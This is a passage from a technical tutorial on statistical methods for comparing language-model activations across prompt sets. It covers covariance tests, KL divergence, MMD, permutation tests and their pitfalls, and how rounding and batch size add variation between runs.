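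Researchers also compare the effective ranks of the two sets directly. In the two-dimensional example, the round cloud has an effective rank of 2 and the stretched one has 1.1. Another definition divides the eigenvalues by their sum and takes the exponential of their entropy, known in quantum physics as the von Neumann entropy. Neither version can detect a rotation, because a cloud stretched along one diagonal has the same effective rank as a cloud stretched equally along the other. The estimate also depends on sample size. If the true effective rank is 50, as in the identity example, the estimate is about 33 with 100 prompts and about 40 with 200, so the two sets should contain the same number of prompts.

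Like the squared distance between means, the Frobenius distance gives most weight to directions with high variance. Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021), in *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, found a related weakness in linear centred kernel alignment, which also uses Frobenius norms but compares two representations of the same inputs. They deleted principal components from BERT's last layer, starting with the smallest, and had to remove 97% of them before the measure showed a bigger change than a different random seed would cause. By then, a sentiment probe's accuracy had fallen from 80% to 63%.

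### Testing whether the covariances are equal

The classical test is a likelihood-ratio test, which asks how much better the data fit two normal distributions with separate covariance matrices than two with a common one. In the version known as Box's M, the statistic is

$$M=(n+m-2)\log|S|-(n-1)\log|\hat\Sigma_P|-(m-1)\log|\hat\Sigma_Q|,$$

where $S$ is the pooled covariance matrix and $|\cdot|$ is the determinant, the product of the variances along the principal axes. If the data are normal, the covariances are equal and $n$ and $m$ are much larger than $d$, then $M$ approximately follows a chi-squared distribution with $d(d+1)/2$ degrees of freedom.

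Box's M needs more prompts than dimensions in each set, because otherwise a determinant is zero and its logarithm is infinite. The chi-squared approximation becomes inaccurate well before the number of prompts falls that low. In *Two sample tests for high-dimensional covariance matrices*, Li and Chen (2012) simulated normal data with 40 dimensions and 60 observations per set. At a nominal 5% level, the ordinary likelihood-ratio test rejected a true null hypothesis in all 1,000 runs. In this setting $M$ averages about 1,310 when the covariances are equal, but the chi-squared distribution has a mean of 820 and a standard deviation of 40. Box's correction factor lowers the average to about 860, which is still too high.

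Li and Chen's own test avoids determinants. It estimates the squared Frobenius distance $\|\Sigma_P-\Sigma_Q\|_F^2$ and removes the bias in the same way as Chen and Qin's test for means, by leaving out the terms that pair a vector with itself. If the vectors in each set are centred on that set's mean, the main part of the statistic is

$$T=\frac{\sum_{i\neq j}(x_i^\top x_j)^2}{n(n-1)}+\frac{\sum_{i\neq j}(y_i^\top y_j)^2}{m(m-1)}-\frac{2\sum_{i,j}(x_i^\top y_j)^2}{nm}.$$

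The full version has further terms that make it exactly unbiased. The squared dot product of two vectors equals the dot product of their lists of pairwise coordinate products, so this is Chen and Qin's statistic applied to those products. When the covariances are equal, its standard deviation is about $2\left(\frac1n+\frac1m\right)\operatorname{tr}(\Sigma^2)$. That is 2.0 in the 50-dimensional example, where chance contributed 51.5 to the uncorrected squared distance.

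The test works best when many entries of the covariance matrix change a little. In one simulation, with 40 dimensions and 60 observations per set, Li and Chen gave neighbouring coordinates a covariance of 0.3 in one set and none in the other. Their test detected the difference in 73% of runs, compared with 51% for a likelihood-ratio test corrected for high dimensions. Another version of their test checks only the covariance between two parts of the vector. A researcher could join the activations from two layers and use this version to test whether the covariance between the layers changes.

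The p-value of Li and Chen's test relies on a normal approximation, which requires that the variance not be concentrated in a few directions. With skewed data in 32 dimensions, the test had a false positive rate of 12% to 16% instead of 5%, although the rate was close to 5% at 700 dimensions. Zhang, Wang and Zhu (2022) point out that existing tests reject too often or too rarely when their assumptions fail. In *Two-Sample Test for High-Dimensional Covariance Matrices*, they replace the normal approximation with a weighted sum of chi-squared variables.

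A test that adds up squared differences is weak when only a few entries change. Cai, Liu and Xia (2013), in *Two-Sample Covariance Matrix Testing and Support Recovery*, instead use the largest standardised difference between entries,

$$M_{\max}=\max_{i\le j}\frac{(\hat\sigma_{ij,P}-\hat\sigma_{ij,Q})^2}{\hat\theta_{ij,P}/n+\hat\theta_{ij,Q}/m},$$

where $\hat\sigma_{ij}$ is the sample covariance of coordinates $i$ and $j$, and $\hat\theta_{ij}$ estimates the variance of their centred product. The researcher rejects equality if $M_{\max}$ exceeds $4\log d-\log\log d+q_\alpha$, where $q_{0.05}\approx2.72$. This corresponds to a z-score of about 4.1 in 50 dimensions and 5.8 in 4,096, so the threshold rises slowly even though the number of entries grows more than 6,000-fold. The test also identifies the pair of coordinates that changed. Its weakness is that it depends on the choice of coordinates.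 If the variance rises along a direction spread over thousands of coordinates, each entry changes too little to stand out. Rotating the activations makes no difference to Li and Chen's statistic.

### Mean and covariance terms in the Gaussian KL divergence

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence combines both kinds of difference in one number. It measures how badly $Q$ describes data from $P$, as the average of $\log(p/q)$ over that data, where $p$ and $q$ are the densities. For two normal distributions,

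$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\|Q)=\underbrace{\tfrac12\,\delta^\top\Sigma_Q^{-1}\delta}_{\text{mean term}}+\underbrace{\tfrac12\left[\operatorname{tr}(\Sigma_Q^{-1}\Sigma_P)-d-\log\frac{|\Sigma_P|}{|\Sigma_Q|}\right]}_{\text{covariance term}}.$$

The mean term is half the squared Mahalanobis distance between the means, measured with $Q$'s covariance matrix. The covariance term is zero only if the two matrices are equal. For the round and stretched clouds, the mean term is zero and the covariance term is 3.43. Reversing the roles of $P$ and $Q$ reduces the covariance term to 0.83, because points from the stretched cloud are less surprising under the round distribution than points from the round cloud are under the stretched one. Researchers often average the two directions to get a symmetric measure.

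Sampling error inflates the covariance term much more than the mean term, so the split is not a reliable guide to how much of a difference lies in the location of the activations and how much in their spread. With 100 prompts per set in 50 dimensions, and no true difference in mean or covariance, the estimated mean term averages about 1.0 and the covariance term about 26.6, so the covariance term makes up 96% of the total by chance alone. For normal data this holds whatever the common covariance matrix is, because applying the same invertible linear map to both sets doesn't change the KL divergence. Ponde and colleagues report a covariance share of 93–94% for one pair of sets with those sample sizes and dimensions, but this is not evidence that the sets differ in spread.

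Ponde and colleagues also compute a KL divergence for each neuron, using histograms with 50 bins, and average over neurons. This does not assume normality, but it ignores correlations between neurons. The true value for the two clouds would be zero, because each coordinate has the same distribution in both. With 100 sentences and 50 bins, each bin holds only two sentences on average, so the histograms will differ by chance.

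### Maximum mean discrepancy and energy distance

If one set forms a single cluster and the other forms two, their means and covariances may still match. A test for any difference therefore needs a richer transformation than products of pairs. Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) makes the transformation implicitly with a kernel $k(x,y)$, a function that gives the similarity of two activation vectors. Its square is

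$$\mathrm{MMD}^2=\mathbb E\,k(X,X')+\mathbb E\,k(Y,Y')-2\,\mathbb E\,k(X,Y),$$

where $X$ and $X'$ are independent draws from $P$, and $Y$ and $Y'$ are independent draws from $Q$. It compares the average similarity within the sets with the average similarity between them. *Regularized f-Divergence Kernel Tests* (2026) gives the unbiased estimate for sets of unequal size:

$$\widehat{\mathrm{MMD}}^2=\frac{\sum_{i\neq j}k(x_i,x_j)}{n(n-1)}+\frac{\sum_{i\neq j}k(y_i,y_j)}{m(m-1)}-\frac{2\sum_{i,j}k(x_i,y_j)}{nm}.$$

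If the kernel is the dot product, the MMD statistic is Chen and Qin's statistic for the mean. If the kernel is the squared dot product of centred vectors, the MMD statistic is the main part of Li and Chen's statistic for the covariance. The usual choice is the Gaussian kernel, $k(x,y)=\exp(-\|x-y\|^2/2\ell^2)$, where the bandwidth $\ell$ sets the distance at which two vectors stop counting as similar. This kernel is characteristic, meaning that MMD is zero only if the two distributions are identical. *Learning Deep Kernels for Non-Parametric Two-Sample Tests* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2020) recommends computing the p-value by shuffling the set labels, because the statistic's distribution under the null hypothesis depends on both the data and the kernel.

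For the round and stretched clouds, MMD² with a bandwidth of 1 is 0.051. With 100 prompts per set, the standard deviation of the MMD² estimate under the null hypothesis is about 0.007, so the test detects the difference almost every time.

If the bandwidth $\ell$ is very small, the kernel treats every pair of vectors as dissimilar and the estimate is mostly noise. If it is very large, the kernel is nearly linear in squared distance, and MMD² reduces to $\|\delta\|^2/\ell^2$, which depends only on the mean shift $\delta$. A common default is the median distance between pairs of vectors, but in high dimensions this acts much like a very large bandwidth because all the distances are similar. With 4,096 independent coordinates of variance 1, for example, the distance between two vectors is about $90.5\pm1$. A Gaussian kernel with this bandwidth is almost linear over such a narrow range, so the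 test responds mainly to a mean shift or a difference in total variance, and barely to a change in correlations.

Energy distance needs no bandwidth:

$$2\,\mathbb E\|X-Y\|-\mathbb E\|X-X'\|-\mathbb E\|Y-Y'\|.$$

Energy distance is also zero only when the distributions are equal. *Two Sample Testing in High Dimension via Maximum Mean Discrepancy* (2021) gives a single formula that covers both measures, with energy distance using distances where MMD uses similarities. Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar (2025), in *Visualizing token importance for black-box language models*, chose energy distance partly because it works directly from pairwise comparisons and responds to more than the mean. They used it to test whether replacing one token in a prompt changes the distribution of a model's responses, so their vectors represent output text rather than internal activations. Energy distance requires one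 fewer choice than MMD, but it still has the problem of nearly equal distances.

### Classifiers and learned kernels

A classifier two-sample test checks whether a classifier beats guessing on held-out prompts. The classifier need not be a linear probe. With 100 held-out prompts, 59 or more correct answers give a p-value below 0.05. The test can find only differences that the classifier can learn. Logistic regression would miss the stretched cloud, but a small neural network could find it, as could logistic regression with products of coordinates as extra inputs.

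Liu and colleagues show that this test is almost a special case of MMD. If the kernel records only whether the classifier assigns both inputs to the first set, MMD equals the distance between accuracy and one half. Accuracy ignores the classifier's confidence, since a prompt just over the decision boundary counts as much as one far beyond it. Comparing the classifier's average scores on the two sets keeps that information.

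Liu and colleagues also propose learning the kernel. In their example, two distributions each have nine clusters with the same centres, but the clusters are all round in one distribution and stretched in different directions in the other. A Gaussian kernel treats every region alike, so it needs many observations to detect the difference. Liu and colleagues instead pass the inputs through a neural network and apply a Gaussian kernel to the result. They train the network to maximise the estimated MMD² divided by its standard deviation, which approximately maximises power in large samples. In *Maximum Mean Discrepancy Test is Aware of Adversarial Attacks*, Gao, Liu and colleagues (2021) found that an untuned Gaussian kernel missed adversarial images that tuned and learned kernels detected.

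Learning a kernel can produce false positives, because a kernel chosen to make the two sets look different also exaggerates chance differences between them. If the researcher then shuffles the labels but keeps the kernel, which was chosen using the observed labels, the observed difference will tend to exceed the shuffled ones even when the distributions are the same. Even without a neural network, picking the best of ten unrelated kernels, each tested at the 5% level, raises the false positive rate to about 40%.

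There are two valid ways to test with a kernel fitted using the labels. Liu and colleagues split the data, fit the kernel on one part, and compute both the statistic and its shuffled values on the other. A researcher can instead refit the kernel after every shuffle, so that the shuffled labels get the same advantage as the real ones. This uses all the prompts for testing but requires training the network hundreds of times. Refitting takes little computation when the kernel is chosen from a short list of bandwidths, because the researcher only has to take the largest standardised statistic in each shuffle. Classifiers, and any layer or principal component selected using the labels, also need one of these two procedures.

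### Choosing a test

A general test can detect any difference given enough prompts, but with a few hundred it may miss a difference that a more specific test would find easily. The table gives rough detection rates, from large-sample approximations, for normal data with 50 dimensions and 100 prompts per set. The covariance matrix of $P$ is the identity. "Squared Frobenius" is Li and Chen's test, and "largest entry" is Cai and colleagues' test. "Total variance" compares the traces of the two covariance matrices. The MMD test uses a Gaussian kernel with a bandwidth of 10, the typical distance between two vectors.

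| True difference in $Q$ | Squared Frobenius | Largest entry | Total variance | MMD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation of 0.9 between two coordinates | 20% | 90% | 5% | 5% |
| Correlation of 0.2 between all neighbouring coordinates | 60% | 20% | 5% | 5% |
| Every standard deviation 10% larger | 25% | 10% | over 99% | 35% |
| Mean shift of 0.1 SD in every coordinate | 5% | 5% | 5% | 70% |

The false positive rate is 5%, so tests with a detection rate of 5% are no better than guessing. The first row is the stretched cloud with 48 coordinates of noise added. MMD detected the stretch almost every time in two dimensions but is useless here. To reach 80% power, the largest-entry test needs about 90 prompts per set, the squared-Frobenius test about 300 and MMD about 6,000. A smaller or learned bandwidth would help MMD, but choosing it also requires data.

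Researchers should choose a test based on the difference they expect. If one set of prompts might produce more varied activations, comparing total variances is simple and powerful. The largest-entry test suits activations whose individual coordinates are meaningful, and the squared-Frobenius test suits a change spread over many correlations. MMD or a nonlinear classifier makes more sense when the researcher has no particular expectation and has thousands of prompts, or when the researcher has first reduced the activations to a few dimensions without using the labels. A researcher who runs several tests should choose them beforehand and correct for the number of tests.

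A significant result from a general test does not identify what changed. Subtracting each set's mean and running the test again can help identify it. If the difference disappears and the test still has adequate power, a mean shift probably accounts for most of the difference. If the difference remains, and there are many more prompts than dimensions, the researcher can whiten each set with its own covariance matrix and test for a difference in shape. The p-values of these follow-up tests are only approximate unless the researcher repeats the centring and whitening in every shuffle, because both steps use the set labels.

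## Permutation baselines

Many of the p-values so far have come from formulas, such as the F distribution for Hotelling's test or the normal approximation for Li and Chen's. Each formula rests on assumptions about the activations that may be false. A permutation test instead shuffles the set labels to estimate what results would arise by chance. Phipson and Smyth (2010), in *Permutation P-values Should Never Be Zero*, trace the idea to Fisher, who proposed trying every possible relabelling in 1935, and to Dwass, who proposed trying a random sample of relabellings in 1957.

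### The algorithm

Put all the activation vectors in one list $Z=(z_1,\dots,z_{n+m})$, with the $n$ vectors from $P$ first.

1. Compute the chosen statistic with the real labels, and call it $t_0$.
2. Shuffle the labels at random, keeping $n$ vectors in one group and $m$ in the other.
3. Recompute the statistic for the shuffled groups.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 to get $B$ shuffled values, $t_1,\dots,t_B$.
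5. Report
$$p=\frac{1+\#\{b: t_b\ge t_0\}}{1+B}.$$

Every shuffle reuses the stored activations, so the model runs only once per prompt. The researcher must shuffle the prompts, not the distances or similarities between them, because the pairs overlap. With 200 prompts, a statistic such as MMD uses 19,900 pairs, and each prompt appears in 199 of them. Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar (2025) point out in *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models* that when sets of model outputs are compared, the similarity scores are correlated, so they are not exchangeable even when the outputs are.

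The p-value is valid if the vectors are exchangeable under the null hypothesis, as independent prompts are when $P=Q$. To see why, let $\pi_b$ be the reordering used in shuffle $b$, and suppose we first reorder the whole list $Z$ by another random permutation, $\pi_0$. By exchangeability, this does not change the joint distribution of $t_0,\dots,t_B$. The statistics now come from the lists $\pi_0Z,\ \pi_1\pi_0Z,\dots,\pi_B\pi_0Z$, which are $B+1$ independent random orderings of the same vectors, so $t_0$ is equally likely to have any rank among the $B+1$ statistics. The chance that $t_0$ is among the $k$ largest, which is when $p\le k/(B+1)$, is therefore $k/(B+1)$, or less if there are ties. With $B=999$ and $\alpha=0.05$, the false positive rate is at most 5%.

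The proof doesn't depend on the number of dimensions, the shape of the distribution or the choice of statistic. Using a poor statistic or too few prompts lowers the power without raising the false positive rate. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) used a permutation test with 500 shuffles to check whether a method had removed a concept from BERT's representations. On one dataset, the test rejected independence between concept and representation in 0 of 20 subsamples of 1,000 examples and in 13 of 20 subsamples of 5,000. The concept was still present, but the test had too little power to detect it with 1,000 examples.

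### The smallest attainable p-value

The 1 in the numerator counts the real labelling as one of the possible labellings. Researchers often leave it out and report the share of shuffled values that reach $t_0$. Phipson and Smyth show that this raises the false positive rate to $(\lfloor B\alpha\rfloor+1)/(B+1)$, where the brackets mean rounding down. At $\alpha=0.05$, the rate is 5.1% with 1,000 shuffles and 9.5% with 20.

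The error matters most when there are many tests, because the p-value can then be exactly zero. In Phipson and Smyth's example of 30,000 genes with 1,000 shuffles each, about 30 genes will have a p-value of zero even if no gene differs between the groups, and no correction for multiple testing can remove them. Testing 4,096 activation coordinates the same way would produce about four p-values of zero.

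With the correct formula, the smallest possible p-value from $B$ shuffles is $1/(B+1)$. Passing a Bonferroni correction over 4,096 coordinates at $\alpha=0.05$ therefore requires at least 81,919 shuffles.

The number of distinct relabellings also limits how small $p$ can be. There are $\binom{n+m}{n}$ relabellings, but they give only half as many distinct values when the groups are equal in size and the statistic ignores which group is which, as the squared distance and MMD do. With five items in each group there are 126 values, so $p$ cannot fall below about 0.008. With three in each group there are 10, so the test can never reject at the 5% level. With so few relabellings, random shuffles often repeat one another or the real labelling, which makes the formula slightly conservative. *Exact testing with random permutations* (2014) proves that the formula is exact if every shuffle gives a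 distinct grouping other than the real one.

### What a rejection means

A permutation test's null hypothesis is that the two distributions are identical. Using a statistic based on means does not make it a test of equal means, because the two sets can have the same mean without being exchangeable.

Suppose one coordinate has mean 0 in both sets, but its standard deviation is 2 in a set of $n=50$ prompts and 1 in a set of $m=150$. The true variance of the difference between the averages is $\sigma_P^2/n+\sigma_Q^2/m=0.087$. The variance of the shuffled differences is approximately $\sigma_P^2/m+\sigma_Q^2/n=0.047$, with the sample sizes swapped. Because the shuffled differences vary too little, the test rejects about 15% of the time at a nominal 5% level. If the standard deviations are reversed, so that the larger set varies more, the rate falls below 1%. The two variances agree when the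 sets have equal numbers of prompts, which is a good reason to use sets of equal size.

A permutation test can also fail to reject the null hypothesis because the chosen statistic doesn't capture the difference. Rauba and colleagues acknowledge this limitation in their own test, which detects only differences that show up in the similarity scores.

### A covariance difference that does not exist

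The problem is worse for covariances, because shuffling can turn a mean shift into variance. In a hypothetical example, two normally distributed sets in 50 dimensions have 100 prompts each. Both have the identity as their covariance matrix, but their means are 20 apart. Each sample covariance matrix is computed after subtracting the set's own average, so the gap doesn't affect the observed normalised Frobenius distance, which is about 0.82, the chance value calculated earlier for these dimensions.

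Each shuffled group contains about 50 prompts from each set, and the two sets lie 10 units to either side of the group's average. This adds about $10^2=100$ to the variance along the line between the means. Each shuffled covariance matrix then has an entry of about 101 in that direction, which accounts for most of the matrix's norm of about 102. The entry is nearly the same in both groups, because if one group has 55 prompts from $P$ and 45 from $Q$, the other has 45 from $P$ and 55 from $Q$, and the two mixtures have the same spread.

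The difference between the matrices comes from sampling error. The covariances between the gap direction and the other 49 directions contribute about 200 to the squared distance, the entries among those 49 directions about 50, and the gap direction's own variance about 8. The normalised distance after shuffling is therefore

$$\tilde F\approx\frac{\sqrt{258}}{102}\approx0.16 .$$

The observed 0.82 is far above every shuffled value, so the test gives its smallest possible p-value even though the covariances do not differ. Even when the means are only 5 apart, the shuffled values average about 0.69, still well below 0.82. The test is still exact for the null hypothesis $P=Q$, which is false here, but rejecting that hypothesis is not evidence that the covariances differ.

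The remedy is to subtract each set's average once, using the real labels, and then shuffle the centred vectors. The shuffled values then return to about 0.82, close to the observed value. Recentring after each shuffle does not help, because the covariance formula already subtracts each shuffled set's average. Centring with the real labels makes the test approximate, because the centred vectors in each set sum to zero and are no longer exactly exchangeable. The error is small with 100 prompts per set but can matter with ten.

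Ponde and colleagues do not describe centring each set before shuffling. In GPT-OSS-20B, they report $\tilde F=1.238$ and $p<0.001$ for the computer science and Shakespeare sentences, which form two separate clusters. The gap between the clusters alone could produce that p-value. The size of $\tilde F$ is better evidence that the covariances differ. For normal data with equal covariances, 50 dimensions and 100 sentences per set, the average chance value cannot exceed 0.82, so the covariances probably do differ. For tweets with and without hate speech, Ponde and colleagues report $\tilde F=0.416$ and $p=0.025$. The averages of those two sets nearly coincide, so the lack of centring should matter much less.

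### Paired prompts and shared templates

If each prompt appears in two versions, the researcher should keep the pairs together. Let $d_i=x_i-y_i$ be the difference between the two activation vectors in pair $i$. If swapping the versions does not change the distribution of the pair, then $d_i$ and $-d_i$ are equally likely. Each shuffle multiplies every $d_i$ by $+1$ or $-1$ at random, with one sign for the whole vector, and recomputes the length of the average difference.

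Shuffling paired prompts as though they were unrelated loses the noise reduction that pairing provides. In the earlier example with 4,096 dimensions and a correlation of 0.9 within pairs, chance contributed 8.2 to the squared distance, and a shift of 0.1 standard deviations in every coordinate raised the total to about 49. Ordinary shuffling gives squared distances around 82, so the observed 49 would look smaller than chance and the shift would be missed.

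Prompts that share a template or a task also need to keep a common label when labels are shuffled, because they tend to produce similar activations. If the 100 prompts in each set come from five templates, the researcher shuffles the labels of all ten templates, and the smallest possible p-value is 0.008 however many prompts each template generates. The 16 exam subjects in the study by Rahimi Noshanagh and Dehghani Amirabad, eight of each kind, can be relabelled in 12,870 ways. Phipson and Smyth recommend shuffling samples and not genes, since genes are usually correlated. The same reasoning applies to the coordinates of an activation vector, which are also correlated.

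Helm and Priebe (2026), in *When prompt perturbations break your A/B test*, show that a test can fail badly when it ignores shared wording. They had language models play shoppers, asked each shopper about a product using several paraphrases, and compared the answers for two products. As a check, they split 50 paraphrases of a request for sneakers into two halves and compared the halves. Two standard paired tests, which treat the shoppers as independent, rejected the null hypothesis in more than 80% of runs in some settings. A paraphrase that makes one shopper more interested tends to affect the others in the same way, so adding shoppers does not average out the effect.

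Helm and Priebe's own test averages over the shoppers and then flips the sign of each paraphrase's average difference. With 50 shoppers, its false positive rate stayed close to 5%. Five paraphrases give 32 sign patterns, two of which produce the largest possible absolute value, so the exact p-value cannot fall below $2/32=0.0625$ and the test can never reject at the 5% level. A sixth paraphrase lowers that limit to 0.031. The test's power therefore cannot approach 1 as the number of shoppers grows when there are very few paraphrases, although Helm and Priebe state that it does for any number of paraphrases. They studied answers rather than activations, but the same argument about what to shuffle applies to both.

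### Searching over layers or features

A researcher who tests 30 layers and reports the largest difference is more likely to find a large one by chance than a researcher who tests a single layer. To account for this in a permutation test, the researcher applies the same shuffled labels at every layer, records the largest statistic for each shuffle, and compares the real maximum with these shuffled maxima. The proof still applies because the maximum is itself a statistic. To judge a particular layer, the researcher compares its statistic with the same distribution of maxima. Westfall and Young set out this approach to multiple testing in 1993.

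A threshold based on the maximum statistic across layers is less strict than Bonferroni when layers are correlated, as they usually are, since each layer adds to the same residual stream. For a statistic that behaves like a z-score, the Bonferroni threshold for 30 layers is 3.14. If the layers were all identical, the threshold based on the maximum would be only 1.96. The statistics must be on comparable scales, or the layer with the largest activations will supply every maximum. One solution is to standardise each layer's statistic by its mean and standard deviation over all the labellings, including the real one.

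Standardising across features within each shuffle can hide a large effect. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026), in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, encountered this problem with a sparse autoencoder, a network that represents an activation vector using many learned features, few of them active at once. They used about 32,000 features to compare Qwen3-1.7B-Instruct's answers to introspective questions, such as "what fascinates you?", with its answers to practical requests, such as recipes. They ranked the features by z-scores, which express each feature's difference relative to the mean and standard deviation across all features. When they also used z-scores in the permutation test, the statistic was larger under random labels than under the real ones.

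The z-score discards the overall size of the differences, so it would stay the same if shuffling made every feature's difference a hundred times smaller. Under random labels, the standard deviation across features reflects only noise, so a feature with a tiny difference can still have a large z-score. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen therefore used the largest raw difference. It was 31.55 with the real labels and averaged 1.43 over 200 shuffles, none of which reached the real value, so $p=1/201$. The z-scored test would still have had the correct false positive rate, but it would have missed an obvious difference. They shuffled individual answers, although the model had given 100 answers to each of only 40 prompts, so the shuffled values probably vary too little.

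### Refitting the probe

Like a learned kernel, a probe needs to be refitted after every shuffle unless the researcher holds out separate prompts for the test. For example, a linear probe in 2,880 dimensions can fit 200 coin-toss labels perfectly. If the researcher keeps this probe and shuffles the labels, its predictions match the new labels only about half the time, and the test gives the smallest possible p-value even though the original labels were random. If the researcher refits the probe after each shuffle, its accuracy is perfect every time, so the p-value is 1.

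If the probe scores 100% even on shuffled labels, the permutation test is valid but can't detect a difference, because the real labels can't score higher. Cross-validation makes a difference detectable by predicting each prompt's label with a probe trained on other prompts. The training sets overlap, so the predictions are not independent, and the accuracy can vary more than it would with the same number of independent predictions. The probe therefore still needs to be refitted after each shuffle, so that the shuffled accuracies include this variation.

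Refitting can take little compute. *Excess Separability* (Braun, 2026) uses ridge-regression probes to look for signs that a model saw benchmark questions during training. Ridge regression's predictions are linear in the labels: $\hat u=\Pi\tilde y$, where $\tilde y$ holds the labels as $\pm1$ and the matrix $\Pi$ depends only on the activations and the cross-validation folds. Once $\Pi$ is computed, refitting to a shuffled labelling takes a single matrix multiplication, whereas logistic regression has to be fitted from the data again for each shuffle. Braun estimates that 1,000 shuffles over 24 layers, with 1,000 questions per set, would take seconds on a laptop.

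Braun's results also show that holding an estimated quantity fixed during the shuffles can make a p-value too small. The test subtracts a correction for differences in wording, estimated by splitting the reference questions in two, and the shuffles kept this correction fixed. In four audits of deliberately contaminated models, Braun re-estimated the correction from different random splits and found that its standard deviation was 1.30 to 1.56 times that of the shuffled statistic. Including this variation raised the only significant p-value from 0.0075 to 0.0745.

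### Other baselines

Several other procedures provide a baseline for a difference in activations, but they answer different questions.

| Baseline | What the researcher randomises | Question |
|---|---|---|
| Permutation test | Set labels, many times | Would chance produce a difference this large if $P=Q$? |
| Control task | Labels, before retraining the probe | How accurate is the probe when there is nothing to find? |
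| Random directions | The direction, with real labels | Is this direction better than an arbitrary one? |
| Split half | The division of one set into two | Does the procedure report differences within a single set? |
| Bootstrap | The sample of prompts | How much would the estimate vary with other prompts? |

Hewitt and Liang introduced control tasks in 2019 because a probe's accuracy depends on what the probe can learn as well as on what the activations encode. They trained probes on random labels and calculated selectivity, the accuracy on the real labels minus the accuracy on the random ones. Selectivity measures how large this difference is, whereas a permutation test gives a p-value. Braun also uses random labels to find programming errors. If a pipeline shows positive selectivity on them, information about the test prompts has probably leaked into training, often through standardisation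 or the division into folds.

Random directions can be a misleading baseline when the sets differ greatly. In the example with means 20 apart in 50 dimensions, a typical random direction separates the sets with an AUROC of about 0.91. A probe with an AUROC of 0.95 would barely beat that baseline, even though the sets hardly overlap. Random directions are more useful for testing whether a particular direction is special, especially when researchers add it to a model's activations. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen suppressed three features at once and found that the model filled recipes and instructions with invented codes in 7 of 72 answers. With random directions that distorted the activations by about the same amount, the model did this in at most 6 of 2,400 answers. The random directions did, however, cut the variety of the model's vocabulary by about a third.

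*Rule vs. Consequence* (2026) calls a random-direction baseline a permutation test, although it shuffles no labels. The experiment measured how much the order of applying two directions matters. The real pair scored 0.719, at the 8th percentile of 100 random pairs, and the paper reports $p<0.0001$. One hundred random pairs cannot give a p-value below $1/101$, and the 8th percentile corresponds to about 0.09.

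Chen and Qin ran the split-half check on their leukaemia patients, and Braun suggests repeating it 20 times. The check can expose a faulty test, as it did for Helm and Priebe, but it cannot reveal a confound between the two sets, because both halves come from the same set. Halves are also smaller than the full sets, which makes the distance expected by chance larger. In the 50-dimensional example, the normalised Frobenius distance expected by chance is about 1.01 between two halves of 50 prompts, compared with 0.82 between two full sets of 100. Braun therefore asks for a reference set twice as large as the set under test, so that each half is the same size as the set under test.

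The bootstrap estimates how much a statistic would vary across new samples by drawing prompts with replacement from each set and recomputing the statistic. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen use it to check their ranking, and their leading feature stayed first or second in at least 95% of resamples. The bootstrap is a poor test of whether a squared distance is zero. With 100 prompts per set, 4,096 independent coordinates and no true difference, the observed squared distance is about 82. Resampling adds a similar amount of noise, so the bootstrap values centre on about 163, and an interval built from their percentiles lies far above zero. The bootstrap can also understate uncertainty about a probe. Braun found that it produced too many false positives in simulations when it resampled the prompts but did not refit the probe.

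## Assumptions about noise and labels

Neuroscientists average recordings over repeated trials to reduce noise, because a brain responds differently each time it receives the same stimulus. A language model with frozen weights has almost no noise of this kind, so running a prompt again adds almost no evidence. A researcher who runs 100 prompts ten times each has 1,000 vectors but only 100 independent observations. Treating all 1,000 as independent makes the standard errors about 3.2 times too small, and a test at the 5% level then rejects a true null hypothesis more than half the time.

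Repeated runs on the same prompt give different activations if the researcher reads them from text that the model generates. Chat systems usually pick each new token at random according to the model's probabilities, so two answers to one prompt contain different words and produce different vectors. Sampling more answers improves the estimate of the average vector for that prompt, but gives no information about how much the vectors would vary across other prompts.

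### Numerical differences between runs

Small differences remain even when nothing is random. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so the result of a sum depends on the order of the additions, as Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) explain in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* In their example, which uses the 16-bit format bfloat16 common in language models, adding 0.0016 to 0.0027 and then adding 1 gives about 1.008, but adding 0.0016 to 1 and then adding 0.0027 gives exactly 1. A GPU may add numbers in a different order when the number of prompts in a batch changes. Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, attributes most of the variation in hosted models to batch sizes that change with server load (quoted in Willison, 2025).

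Khatri (2026), in *Same Probe, Different Numbers*, measured how batch size affects activations in three models with 4 to 8 billion parameters. In bfloat16, changing the batch size moved the last prompt token's vector by 0.5% to 1.3% of its length, depending on the model. In float16, which has three more bits of precision, the movement was about one-eighth as large. In 32-bit arithmetic, at least 99.9% of the vectors in two of the models were bit-for-bit identical. The movements had no consistent direction and grew little from layer to layer.

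Rounding of this size hardly affects a comparison of two ordinary prompt sets. If differences between prompts account for at least a tenth of a vector's squared length, rounding that moves the vector by 1% adds at most about 0.1% to the variance. Rounding matters more in paired experiments, where the two versions of a prompt may differ by only a few per cent. It could also correlate with the labels if the researcher ran one set on different hardware or at a different precision. Mixing both sets in the same batches prevents this.

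Rounding has a larger effect on generated text, because it can change which of two almost equally probable tokens is chosen. In Khatri's bfloat16 runs, changing the batch size changed the first generated token for 2.1% of prompts, and by the twentieth token the two runs had different tokens for 25%. The classification from a probe applied to the twentieth token changed for 12.9% of the prompts whose text had diverged and 0.15% of the rest. Yuan and colleagues ran a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model in 12 hardware and batch configurations, always choosing the most probable token. Its accuracy on a set of competition mathematics problems had a standard deviation of 9 percentage points across the configurations.

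### Prompts that resemble one another

Different prompts may still not be independent observations. Neighbouring tokens in a prompt share a context, prompts from one template share most of their words, and exam questions in one subject share vocabulary and style. Suppose a set contains $G$ groups of $k$ prompts, each with variance $\sigma^2$ along some direction, and two prompts in the same group have a correlation of $\rho$. The variance of a group's average contains $k$ variances and $k(k-1)$ covariances, all divided by $k^2$. Averaging over the groups gives

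$$\operatorname{Var}(\text{set average})=\frac{\sigma^2}{Gk}\,\big[1+(k-1)\rho\big].$$

Statisticians call the factor in brackets the design effect. Dividing the number of prompts by it gives the number of independent prompts that would be equally informative.

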